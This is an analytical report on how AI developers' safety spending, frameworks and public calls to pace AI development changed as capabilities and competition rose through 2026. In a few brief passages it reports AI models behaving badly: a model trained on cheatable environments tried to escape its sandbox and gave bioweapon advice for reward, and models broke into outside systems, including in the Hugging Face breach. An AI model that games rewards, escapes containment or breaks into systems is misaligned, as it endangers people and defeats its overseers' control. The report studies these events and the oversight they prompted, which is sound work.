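Anthropic waits 14 days before it uses a new model in capabilities research. Nolan reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models. This allows a rare comparison, in which the wait a developer would accept if everybody had to observe it is four to six times as long as the one it observes alone. If a company trained four such models a year, a 90-day wait would limit this research to previous models for 360 days of the year, compared with 56 days under a 14-day wait. The delay matters a great deal to Anthropic, whose core business plan, as Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, is to use AI to build better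 AI.

### Safety work that also improves products

It is often unclear which spending counts as safety spending. The product engineers whom Anthropic reassigned in the spring of 2026 worked partly on reliability, which also benefited customers who wanted fewer outages. Protecting a model's weights keeps them away from competitors as well as terrorists.

Anthropic's work on its training environments is another example. To see what flawed environments do to a model, Anthropic trained one on 80 environments that allowed cheating. The model tried to break out of a simulated sandbox, and it gave advice on making biological weapons when the grading system would reward this. Fixing such environments therefore makes models less dangerous and also more useful, since a customer who asks for working code doesn't want a model that has learned to fake the test results.

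The share of a developer's researchers who work on safety can depend heavily on how safety work is defined. If a developer has 1,000 researchers, of whom 40 work only on safety and 160 on projects that help both safety and sales, its safety share is 4% or 20%, depending on whether the second group counts. If it then moves 20 people from the first group to the second, a critic would be correct to report that the safety team has halved, and so would the company in reporting that 20% of its researchers still work on safety.

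Safety work is evidence of willingness to pay only to the extent that the developer would still do it without any commercial benefit. The Superalignment team's research on AI that did not yet exist probably had little immediate commercial value, so OpenAI's refusals are more informative than the size of its whole safety budget would be. A delay in training is similarly informative, because few customers would ask for one.

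One of Anthropic's projects could eventually provide a better measure. The company has built prototypes of its main research systems under extreme security, partly cut off from outside networks, and is running real workloads on them to find out how much productivity it would lose, which is part of the safety tax. In May it was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years, but by October it planned to run some of its models in isolated environments soon. This might mean that the loss was smaller than expected, or that Anthropic had become willing to accept a larger one.

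### What the spending followed

Safety spending could rise because models become more capable, revenue grows, something goes wrong or governments start to take an interest. Most of the times developers visibly changed the resources they gave to safety, several of these were happening at once.

| Change | Capability | Revenue | Incidents | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI promises 20% of its computing power, July 2023 | GPT-4 was four months old | Growing quickly | No major one | White House obtained voluntary commitments that month |
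| Anthropic moves about 150 engineers, April 2026 | Claude Mythos | Growing quickly | A Claude model broke into an outside system, but nobody noticed until July | EU enforcement powers due in August |
| OpenAI and Anthropic pause some training, July–August 2026 | First evidence of Astra's critical cyber capability | Growing quickly | Hugging Face and Claude break-ins | EU powers took effect |
| Anthropic delays pretraining, November 2026 | Next generation of models | Up 45% in the third quarter | None behind the decision, according to Amodei | Calls for new limits on AI in Washington |

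Anthropic moved its engineers in April, before it knew about the break-ins, so those incidents can't have been the reason. Its worry that thieves would target Mythos suggests that the model's capabilities prompted the move. Revenue made the move easier to afford, but revenue had been growing for years without prompting a move as large.

The November delay is harder to explain. It followed months of discussion of the summer's breaches. Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that political pressure was also growing, with the balance of power in Washington about to shift. A company that expected stricter laws might slow down early to influence them. Amodei announced the delay and proposed legislation in the same essay.

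OpenAI's revenue and the capability of its models both rose in 2023 and 2024 while its Superalignment team went without the promised chips, so higher revenue and capability don't automatically lead to more safety spending. xAI's grade fell in the same months that Anthropic was moving engineers to security, although both companies sell in Europe and faced the same EU deadline. Regulation alone therefore doesn't explain who spends more, unless it affects some developers much more than others.

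Even a developer that steadily increases its safety work can fall behind. Anthropic says it improved its tools for checking training environments with every generation of models, going from a handful of automated classifiers to a review of every environment. But by the spring of 2026 it was creating environments faster than it could check them, which led to the freeze in April. Its spending on these checks probably grew steadily until the freeze.

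## Written safety commitments as capabilities rose: kept, loosened or replaced

Since 2023, the leading AI developers have published safety frameworks, which set out the safeguards required at each level of model capability. A developer that promises not to release a model with some dangerous ability until certain protections are in place is predicting what it will give up for safety, and outsiders can check the prediction once its models approach that ability.

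### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

The oldest and largest of these promises is in OpenAI's 2018 Charter. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race without time for safety precautions, so it committed to stop competing with and start helping any other "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

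Keeping this promise would mean giving up the chance to build AGI first. In 2018 OpenAI was a non-profit laboratory with no commercial product, so it had much less to give up than it does now.

The wording gives OpenAI wide discretion, because OpenAI itself decides whether a rival is safety-conscious and how close it is to AGI. The clause also works badly in a close race. Suppose OpenAI and a rival each have a 60% chance of building AGI within two years. Both would meet the typical trigger, and neither would be clearly ahead. The clause applies most clearly when one project is far ahead, but by then there is little competition left to stop.

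OpenAI kept the Charter when it restructured in October 2025, and the Charter's promise to step aside was still on its website in June 2026. But in April 2026 it published new principles that, according to an article on index.vn, don't mention stepping aside. OpenAI acknowledged in them that it had become a much larger force in the world. It has neither kept nor broken the promise, but it left it out of the newer principles when some forecasters thought AGI was less than two years away.

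### OpenAI's rules for dangerous models

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, covers dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Under the first version, OpenAI would rate a model's risk after accounting for safeguards. It would not release a model rated above "medium" or keep developing one rated "critical".

In April 2025 OpenAI tightened some of these rules and loosened others. It promised to describe its protections in Safeguards Reports, which an internal advisory group would review before the company's leaders decided on a release. But it stopped testing models for dangerous persuasive abilities as part of the framework, and relied on its rules for users to address that risk.

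Under a new clause, OpenAI might release a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one, Fortune (2025) reported. According to The Decoder, the rival's model must lack comparable protections, and the overall level of risk must not increase. The framework also requires OpenAI to announce any such change and to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

The condition about overall risk may be weaker than it looks. Suppose a rival's unprotected model creates a 10% chance of a disaster within a year, and OpenAI's model would create a 5% chance by itself. If the two chances are independent, the total rises to 14.5%. But OpenAI could argue that criminals would use the rival's model anyway, so its own would add almost nothing, and every other developer could argue the same.

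The new version also replaced the "medium" limit. OpenAI now rates what a model could do without safeguards. A model with High capability needs safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before release, and one with Critical capability needs them during development too. "Sufficiently" is less definite than "medium", so a company in a hurry would find the new rule easier to satisfy, though the change is only a rewording if OpenAI judges risk as strictly as before.

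These changes came shortly before the rules began to apply. By June 2025 OpenAI's models were approaching the High level in biology, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and in July the company released the first model that it treated as High. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reports that its models' scores on a set of hacking exercises rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November, after which the company planned as if each new model might reach the High level in cybersecurity too.

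OpenAI did not invoke the clause about rivals when it found in August 2026 that Astra might be Critical. It would have struggled to, because Anthropic had released comparable models with strong safeguards.

### What OpenAI added in 2026

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit California's AI law and the EU's code of practice. The Preparedness Framework remained the foundation, including the parts that go beyond the law. California requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish and can fine them up to $1 million per violation. But developers may change a framework if they publish the new text and a justification. The law therefore does more to deter developers from breaking a rule than from loosening it, and the fine is tiny for a company of OpenAI's size.

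Under the new framework, OpenAI assessed models it had released, but assessed internally deployed ones only in some cases. Two months later, a model meant only for internal research did most of the damage in the Hugging Face breach.

The requirements OpenAI adopted in August cover training and testing as well as release. OpenAI's August account describes a detector that checks a model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of one) the model produces and passes anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. After the most serious alerts, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In June, by contrast, on-call responders had advised that the tests need not stop.

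OpenAI also required stronger evidence of alignment throughout training, and enough separation between systems that a single break-in would not give a model access to the internet. It said it would revise the Preparedness Framework. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, the company considered the framework, written largely in 2023, obsolete for models that can hack on their own.

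OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposed a further rule requiring developers to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Ideally the document would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, like those that aviation and nuclear power companies produce. OpenAI, which resumed frontier training three days after publication, called this an aspiration and was still working on a framework to make it standard practice.

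By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* had arranged the company's safeguards by stage: isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse after release. Together, the 2026 requirements are a clear tightening, but they came after a breach had exposed the gap, so OpenAI had not predicted in its framework what it would need.

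### Anthropic's promise to pause alone

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out AI Safety Levels, which are groups of safeguards for increasingly dangerous models. In the policy's central sentence, quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's scaling outran its safety procedures. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, also describe the old policy as a commitment to pause.

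There were always exceptions, and they grew.

| Version | Would Anthropic pause if its rivals did not? |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Yes, except in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a catastrophe |
| October 2024 | Yes, but it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
| February 2026 | It makes no general promise, but would delay in certain situations that depend on its competitors |
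| April 2026 | As in February, with a clarification that it may also pause in other situations |

Anthropic's policy had an exception before OpenAI's did for cases where rivals were careless. Anthropic's exception attracted less attention than OpenAI's, and many people had understood Anthropic's policy as a firm promise to pause even if rivals did not.

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) presented the February rewrite as a way to reinforce what had worked and improve the rest. The fullest explanation is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. According to Firstpost, Anthropic told Business Insider that it had also considered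 "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen. It withdrew the promise because it expected keeping it to become too burdensome, not because it had tried and failed. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reports that many close observers still thought the company had broken its commitments, and that some no longer believed any developer's promises.

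Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases. The first is when it has, or is about to have, a model that can greatly speed up AI research, and it is clear that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is under control, or until it loses its lead. The second is when every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards. Anthropic will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

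The new policy makes restraint conditional, and neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, which is likely when there are many developers. Suppose Anthropic has four close competitors and each has an 80% chance of having strong safeguards. If those chances are independent, the chance that all four have them is only 41%. Anthropic also needs strong evidence about each competitor, which a secretive one may not provide.

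Anthropic tightened other parts of the policy in the same rewrite. It must now publish a risk report on its models every three to six months. Its board and an oversight trust must approve any decision to go ahead that it justifies mainly by arguing that other companies' models are just as dangerous. It also sets public goals, which it calls ambitious but not hard commitments. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met one of these goals, a better method of finding weaknesses in its safeguards, almost three months early.

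### What happened when Anthropic reached a threshold

The most important threshold in the policy concerns AI that speeds up AI research. One way to meet it is for AI progress to become twice as fast, or for Anthropic to expect that it will, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase. For example, if more computing power and better algorithms each bring a threefold gain in an ordinary year, the combined gain is ninefold. At double the speed, two years of progress would happen in one, for an 81-fold gain.

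In August 2026 Anthropic reported that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the research group METR agreed that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the company had already crossed that threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not by then. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from private figures, which in the example above would mean a gain of about 76-fold instead of 81-fold.

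Anthropic had revised the definition on 8 July, a week before the date that METR examined. Under the revision, the threshold would not count as crossed if AI tools were merely offsetting a slowdown from other causes. For example, if progress would have slowed to half its former speed without AI, tools that kept it constant would have doubled the speed of progress without crossing the threshold. Anthropic explained that it wanted to detect AI improving itself at an accelerating rate, and that this had proved hard to define. That explanation is reasonable, although the timing of the revision suited the company.

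On 10 November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. It could have used the new definition to delay this longer, until the acceleration was visible in released models. But outsiders can't check the judgement properly because, according to Zinner, Anthropic withheld forecasts that METR had wanted to discuss publicly.

Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic would have had to stop training if it reached a comparable threshold without the required safeguards. Under the 2026 policy, it instead plans to run ambitious research projects on security, keep records of all critical AI development and use AI to search those records for suspicious behaviour by people or models. The policy also makes stricter recommendations for the whole industry, such as preventing even a chief executive from getting round the rules on how staff use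 the models, but Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Twenty days after that determination, Anthropic announced its six-week delay in pretraining, which no written rule seems to have required. The company slowed down alone in November, though in February it had declined to promise that it would. In this case, its written policy understated what it would give up.

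A more definite rule may follow, as Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the speed of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

### Google DeepMind and the Seoul commitments

In May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model at all if they couldn't keep its risk below that level.

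This promise applies regardless of what rivals do. But each company sets its own thresholds, so it could raise any that it found inconvenient. Publishing a framework was easier, and most of the leading signatories did so on time. xAI published only a draft before the Paris summit, said it would finish a revised version within three months, and took about six.

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework a few days before the Seoul summit. The framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model could do severe harm without extra safeguards, and includes tests for early signs that a model is approaching one. If those signs appeared before the safeguards were ready, DeepMind would pause development or release, or take other steps to keep the model from passing the critical level without them.

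In February 2025 DeepMind added that its adoption of these measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, because some safeguards do little for society unless everyone has them. For example, a thief who can't steal one company's model may steal an equally capable one from another. Later that year Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the early warning level for cyberattacks, though DeepMind judged that it had not reached the critical level.

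DeepMind tightened its framework in September 2025. It added a critical level for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion. It also extended its safety reviews to some large-scale internal uses of models that could greatly accelerate AI research.

### Relaxed under pressure, or corrected by experience

The table compares the timing of the main changes. "Opus 4" is Claude Opus 4, the first model Anthropic released under its third safety level.

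| Change | Direction | Reason given | How close the threshold was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024: full tests after six months of improvements instead of three | Loosened | Frequent tests left too little time for thorough ones | Seven months before Opus 4 |
| Anthropic, October 2024: a threshold for AI that advances AI research | Tightened | Such AI could outpace safety tests | About two years before Anthropic met a later version |
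| DeepMind, February 2025: safeguards may depend on rivals | Loosened | Some safeguards achieve little alone | Months before an early warning |
| Anthropic, March 2025: no need to define tests for the next safety level in advance | Loosened | Unnecessary complexity | Seven weeks before Opus 4 |
| OpenAI, April 2025: safeguards may depend on rivals | Loosened | A rival might release a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | Three months before its first High model |
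| OpenAI, April 2025: capability ratings replace the "medium" limit | Reworded, perhaps loosened | Clearer focus on severe harm | Three months before its first High model |
| Anthropic, May 2025: security need not stop sophisticated insiders | Loosened | The danger came mainly from users bypassing safeguards, not from theft | Eight days before Opus 4 |
| Anthropic, February 2026: no general promise to pause alone | Loosened | Careless rivals would set the pace | Six weeks before it restricted Claude Mythos |
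| Anthropic, July 2026: narrower definition of accelerated research | Reworded, perhaps loosened | Earlier wording was hard to apply | Possibly already crossed |
| OpenAI, August 2026: monitoring during training and tests | Tightened | The breach and Astra's capabilities | A Critical model was in development |

Developers loosened several safety rules just before the rules would have required them to act. In the clearest example, Anthropic narrowed its security standard in May 2025, eight days before it first had to meet it. The change reduced the protection required against the company's own skilled employees, which is among the most expensive kinds of security.

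But developers would also tend to fix bad rules at such times, because engineers about to apply a rule notice flaws that were hard to foresee when it was written years earlier. Timing alone therefore can't separate the two explanations. Whether a change reduced protection and whether the developer had learned anything new are more helpful questions.

Many early rules look badly designed by that test. Anthropic originally planned to require stronger safeguards for any model that could copy itself and survive without help. It later decided that the level of this ability it had first considered did not require them, so it used that threshold to trigger more tests instead. It also dropped a fixed sixfold safety margin from its testing because nobody could yet say how large a margin was needed. These changes followed from better knowledge of the models, and a developer with no rivals might have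 made them too.

The case of insiders is less clear. Anthropic argued that a model able to help amateurs make weapons was dangerous because many people might misuse it, and that few employees were in a position to steal it. Its 2026 recommendations call for protection against even the most privileged insiders once AI can automate research. These positions are consistent, since a more capable model is more dangerous in the hands of a single thief. But the company has postponed this expensive protection to a level of capability at which it no longer promises to act alone.

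Learning from experience explains the clauses about rivals less well than it explains the other changes. It was already foreseeable in 2023 that a careful company might face careless competitors, and Anthropic changed its policy before such competitors had forced it to choose between maintaining its safeguards and staying competitive. It had, however, learned by 2026 that governments had not stepped in. Competition is the simplest explanation for why OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, which disagree about many details of safety, all gave themselves more freedom to lower or postpone safeguards in response to what competitors do.

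A developer can loosen a safety commitment and remain just as willing to make sacrifices for safety. Suppose it believes that pausing at some threshold would be right in nine cases out of ten, but would let a reckless rival take over in the tenth. It might refuse to promise a pause and still pause in the nine cases. Another developer with the same flexible policy might pause in only one. Outsiders, including rivals, can't tell from the policy's text which kind of developer wrote it, and rivals' own restraint may depend on what they expect that developer to do.

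### Rules that developers obeyed at a cost

Anthropic kept its written commitment when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards in May 2025. Its policy required those safeguards if the company could not rule out that the model was dangerous. Without a written rule, Anthropic could have waited for proof of danger before adding them. The company regards the deadline that the policy created as one of its successes.

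Of these examples, Astra involved the largest sacrifice. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused any work on the model that fell short of its stricter controls, "as required" by the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had put the rule in writing in 2023 and revised it in 2025, and the rule correctly predicted the sacrifice it made in 2026.

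The rule may also have made the decision faster. OpenAI had no comparable rule for agents that misbehaved in a test, and it took weeks to respond properly to the first signs of trouble before the Hugging Face breach. With Astra, it had decided in advance which results would require action and what that action would be. The comparison is imperfect because by August everyone at the company had just seen what a delay could lead to.

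OpenAI paused because a written rule required it to, but the framework set no minimum length, so the company could choose how long to wait.

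## Public statements: developers who say they would slow down if others did

Developers loosened several of their written rules because they did not want to stop while rivals continued. During 2026, leaders of the same companies began to say publicly that AI development should slow down. Most offered to slow down if others did, and asked governments to help arrange it.

### From January to the petition in July

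In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei expected competition between AI companies to intensify and make it harder for them to work on the danger of losing control of AI. He thought legislation was the only solution. A joint slowdown seemed hopeless to him because authoritarian countries would carry on even if every company in the democratic world slowed down. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) highlights a bleak passage in which Amodei calls AI "such a glittering prize" that humanity will find it very hard to restrain.

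On 4 June, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios. It disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code and warned that AI might soon build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, also from June, Amodei was more cautious. He compared AI models to aircraft, which must pass safety tests before they are allowed to fly. He added that AI might soon be more like nuclear material and need stricter rules, but he didn't want to get ahead of the evidence.

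The petition *Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face breach. By the time Mowshowitz reproduced the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 employees of frontier developers had signed it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, but did not ask anybody to slow down. They argued that society might need more time, but that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

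The signatories included Amodei, Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan. According to a count that Mowshowitz quotes, about 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed by that evening. Almost nobody from xAI seems to have signed. A copy of the list that akrolsmir saved the same day (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026) has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous.

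OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the petition. Altman told reporters the next day that OpenAI had helped shape its language and that he had discussed the need to pace AI with White House officials. He also said on a podcast that developers might have to slow down to give society time to "harden" against new capabilities. By then, OpenAI had already paused some of its own training.

Signing the petition reveals little about how much delay a person would accept. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan (2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) that the signatories he had spoken to wanted the option to pause but were not calling for a pause. Nate Soares complained that the wording played down the danger, since "emerging risks" could refer to models that hack other companies today or to machines that might replace humanity. Mowshowitz agrees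 that the phrase is ambiguous but thinks the ambiguity was deliberate and wise, because it let people with very different views sign.

### From September to December

On 3 September, five state lawmakers behind AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California asked AI developers to stop waiting for the federal government. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) calls for a pacing framework that the companies would negotiate themselves and that third parties could verify. The lawmakers wanted it immediately because they thought AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act.

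Three days later Pachocki published *An Alien Mind*, in which he warns against scaling at maximum speed. Altman then told OpenAI's staff that the company might pause voluntarily in coordination with rivals, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

Amodei's September essay came out on 12 September, and here he proposed the kind of coordination he had thought hopeless in January. Amodei gives two reasons for the change: AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI, and the Hugging Face breach had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. His plan has three steps:

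1. Each developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic promised to take only the first step without other developers, and that step doesn't slow it down. Amodei presented the remaining steps as a way for developers to slow down and gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

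OpenAI's more detailed proposal came on 22 November. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that Pachocki wanted shared limits on capability, based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be or when it should start. Altman called the post the most important thing OpenAI had published for some time.

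On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, extended this to limits on how far AI may surpass people. According to Faisal's *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (2026), they wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than lose human control of the future. The limits could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improved. The first proposed safety check would assess how well people can monitor a model, but the company did not specify how a developer would pass it, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

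The day Amodei announced Anthropic's six-week delay, he proposed a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing in general. For the last part, Ortutay reports, Amodei wants to block the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He still rejects stopping or pausing AI development altogether, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

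The table separates what each statement offered from what it asked of others.

| Date in 2026 | Speaker | Offered alone | Asked of others |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Amodei | No slowdown | Laws that bind AI companies |
| 4 June | Anthropic | No slowdown | A mechanism for a global pause |
| 28 July | Petition signatories | No slowdown | US support for developing tools to pace AI |
| 29 July | Altman | No new slowdown | Work with the government on pacing |
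| 6 September | Pachocki | No stated amount of delay | No lab to keep scaling at full speed |
| 12 September | Amodei | Embedded evaluators | Limits on speed, first among democracies |
| 22 November | Pachocki | Publication of OpenAI's perplexity scores | Shared limits on capability |
| 30 November | Altman and Brockman | A similar step to Anthropic's with the next flagship model | Shared limits on superintelligence |
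| 30 November | Amodei | A six-week delay and a 14-day wait before using new models in research | A five-part law |

The most sweeping promises in these statements are to stop if safety proves impossible and to give up superintelligence rather than lose control of it. These promises apply whatever rivals do, but each company decides for itself when they take effect, so outsiders would find it hard to show that a company had broken one.

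### Measuring a limit

A shared limit needs a measure that every company can apply and outsiders can check. OpenAI's published scores are logarithms of perplexity, and lower is better. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) gives scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for more recent models. Pachocki thinks transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity began to emerge in the range below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5's uncertainty about the next piece of text was equivalent to a choice between about 2.7 equally likely options, compared with 2.2 for a model that scores 0.8.

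Perplexity has some weaknesses as a limit. Companies would have to test their models on the same text, and a model that had seen the text in training would get a misleadingly good score. Reinforcement learning can also make a model better at hacking without making it better at predicting text, which is presumably one reason OpenAI wants to use other tests too.

Computing power is easier to count, but a threshold based on it can miss capable models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, writes that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier, so a law that applied only above that number would have missed them. This is a problem for Anthropic's own June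 proposal, which would make testing mandatory starting at a threshold of computing power, though a lower threshold might solve it.

### Why fear and racing can grow together

One would expect conditional restraint if both predictions about rising stakes were partly right. Leaders have become more worried, but competition still keeps most of them from acting alone.

In the earlier two-lab example, the prize and the extra loss are $100 billion each. Suppose slowing down also costs a lab $10 billion in delayed sales. If a joint slowdown removes the danger, both labs gain from it once the probability of catastrophe is above about 7%. A lab gains from slowing down alone only above about 35%. A lab that raised its estimate from 5% to 20% would therefore start calling for a joint slowdown but keep racing.

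OpenAI and Anthropic have nevertheless each accepted delays of several weeks unilaterally. Competition may therefore prevent only long delays, but the developers don't say in their statements how long a delay would be too long.

Amodei also thinks acting alone may work through what he calls a race to the top, in which one company adopts a good practice, recruits prefer that company, and other companies copy the practice. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this method but worries that some recruits name a practice only to fit in at Anthropic. The theory works best for practices that are easy to copy, like access for evaluators. It works less well for a six-week delay, because rivals would lose six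 weeks by copying it and gain ground if they didn't.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page accord provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). It refers vaguely to future laws or regulations, but sets no penalties for violations and no limit on how fast anyone may develop AI. President Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves.

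The accord meets only a small part of the July petition's demands. It covers six American companies, whereas the signatories had asked for an international effort. It also lacks the tools they wanted for controlling the pace of development, which is why Gan's model predicts that it will not slow the race. The outside evaluators are the most useful part, because an agreement on speed would need someone to check compliance. Amodei had proposed embedded evaluators 17 days earlier, so he can claim some influence, although the White House had other reasons to act after a summer of break-ins.

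In September the White House also took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a move Amodei welcomed. A hotline could help each country learn what had gone wrong in the other, but not how fast the other was developing AI.

Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety thanks to Trump's leadership, which suggests that he saw less need for further steps than Amodei did. If officials agree with Sacks, the accord could make a real speed limit less likely.

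### Capture, publicity and China

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Amodei wants to help set the pace of a race that his company, Anthropic, is winning. Anthropic was preparing to list on the stock market and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf accepts that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous, but concludes that the industry should not be allowed to regulate itself.

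A slowdown protects the leader if it limits the speed of progress, but helps the rival if it caps capability. Suppose the leader scores 100 on some measure of capability, its rival scores 90, and both gain 10 points a month, so the leader is one month ahead. If a rule halves everyone's speed, the gap stays at 10 points, but the leader is now two months ahead. If a rule instead caps everyone at 110, the leader reaches the cap after one month and the rival draws level a month later.

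Anthropic proposed a speed limit, and OpenAI proposed caps. If Anthropic was ahead, as Karpf believes, each company emphasised the kind of rule that would suit it. This may be a coincidence, since Amodei also supports capability thresholds and neither company knows exactly what the other has built in private.

Companies might also want rules because the government was already interfering with their releases, and predictable rules could be better for business. Nolan reports that Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials made OpenAI delay the full launch of GPT-5.6. But capture is a weaker explanation for Amodei's position on what the law should contain. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he opposes letting a company escape liability for harm just because it followed the rules. A company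 that wanted a law mainly to protect itself would probably have asked for the opposite of both.

Good publicity is another possible motive. OpenAI raised the idea of a joint pause while former researchers' warnings were spreading and employees were resigning. Siddiqui adds that the company was short of computing power and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A pause in training could have freed chips for paying customers, so even a real pause might have been a smaller sacrifice than it seemed.

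A conditional offer also has a low expected cost when the condition is unlikely to be met. If a joint slowdown would cost a developer $10 billion and it sees a 5% chance that its rivals will agree, promising to join has an expected cost of $500 million. If it also requires China to agree, and puts the chance of that at 10%, the expected cost falls to $50 million. Each added condition can also make the offer sound more generous and responsible.

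The China condition is still more than an excuse. Axios notes that Chinese models with downloadable weights are closing the gap, and a slowdown that lasted longer than the American lead would let China move ahead. Amodei replies that the lead is large enough for reasonable precautions, and that the United States can slow China by other means. He supports three bills to tighten controls on chips and related technology. *The limits of a coalition of democracies* criticises the international half of his June proposals for relying on too narrow a coalition. It argues that countries that had no part in writing the rules are unlikely to follow them, and that if AI is as dangerous as Amodei believes, rules that apply only within a democratic coalition can't contain it. The chip controls add to the difficulty, because he is asking Washington to restrain China's AI industry while seeking China's cooperation.

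### An offer that rivals could accept

Even a purely selfish developer may sincerely call for a joint slowdown. In the two-lab example with the $10 billion delay, each lab expects $40 billion if both slow and $20 billion if both race. But a lab expects $53 billion if it secretly races while its rival slows, so its support for an agreement is no evidence that it would keep one.

A developer could best show that its offer to slow down is sincere rather than strategic by signing a public commitment that takes effect automatically when named rivals sign the same text. The condition has to be attainable, because an offer that required every developer in the world to join would never be tested. If OpenAI's offer required only Anthropic and Google DeepMind to join, those two companies could test its sincerity by signing.

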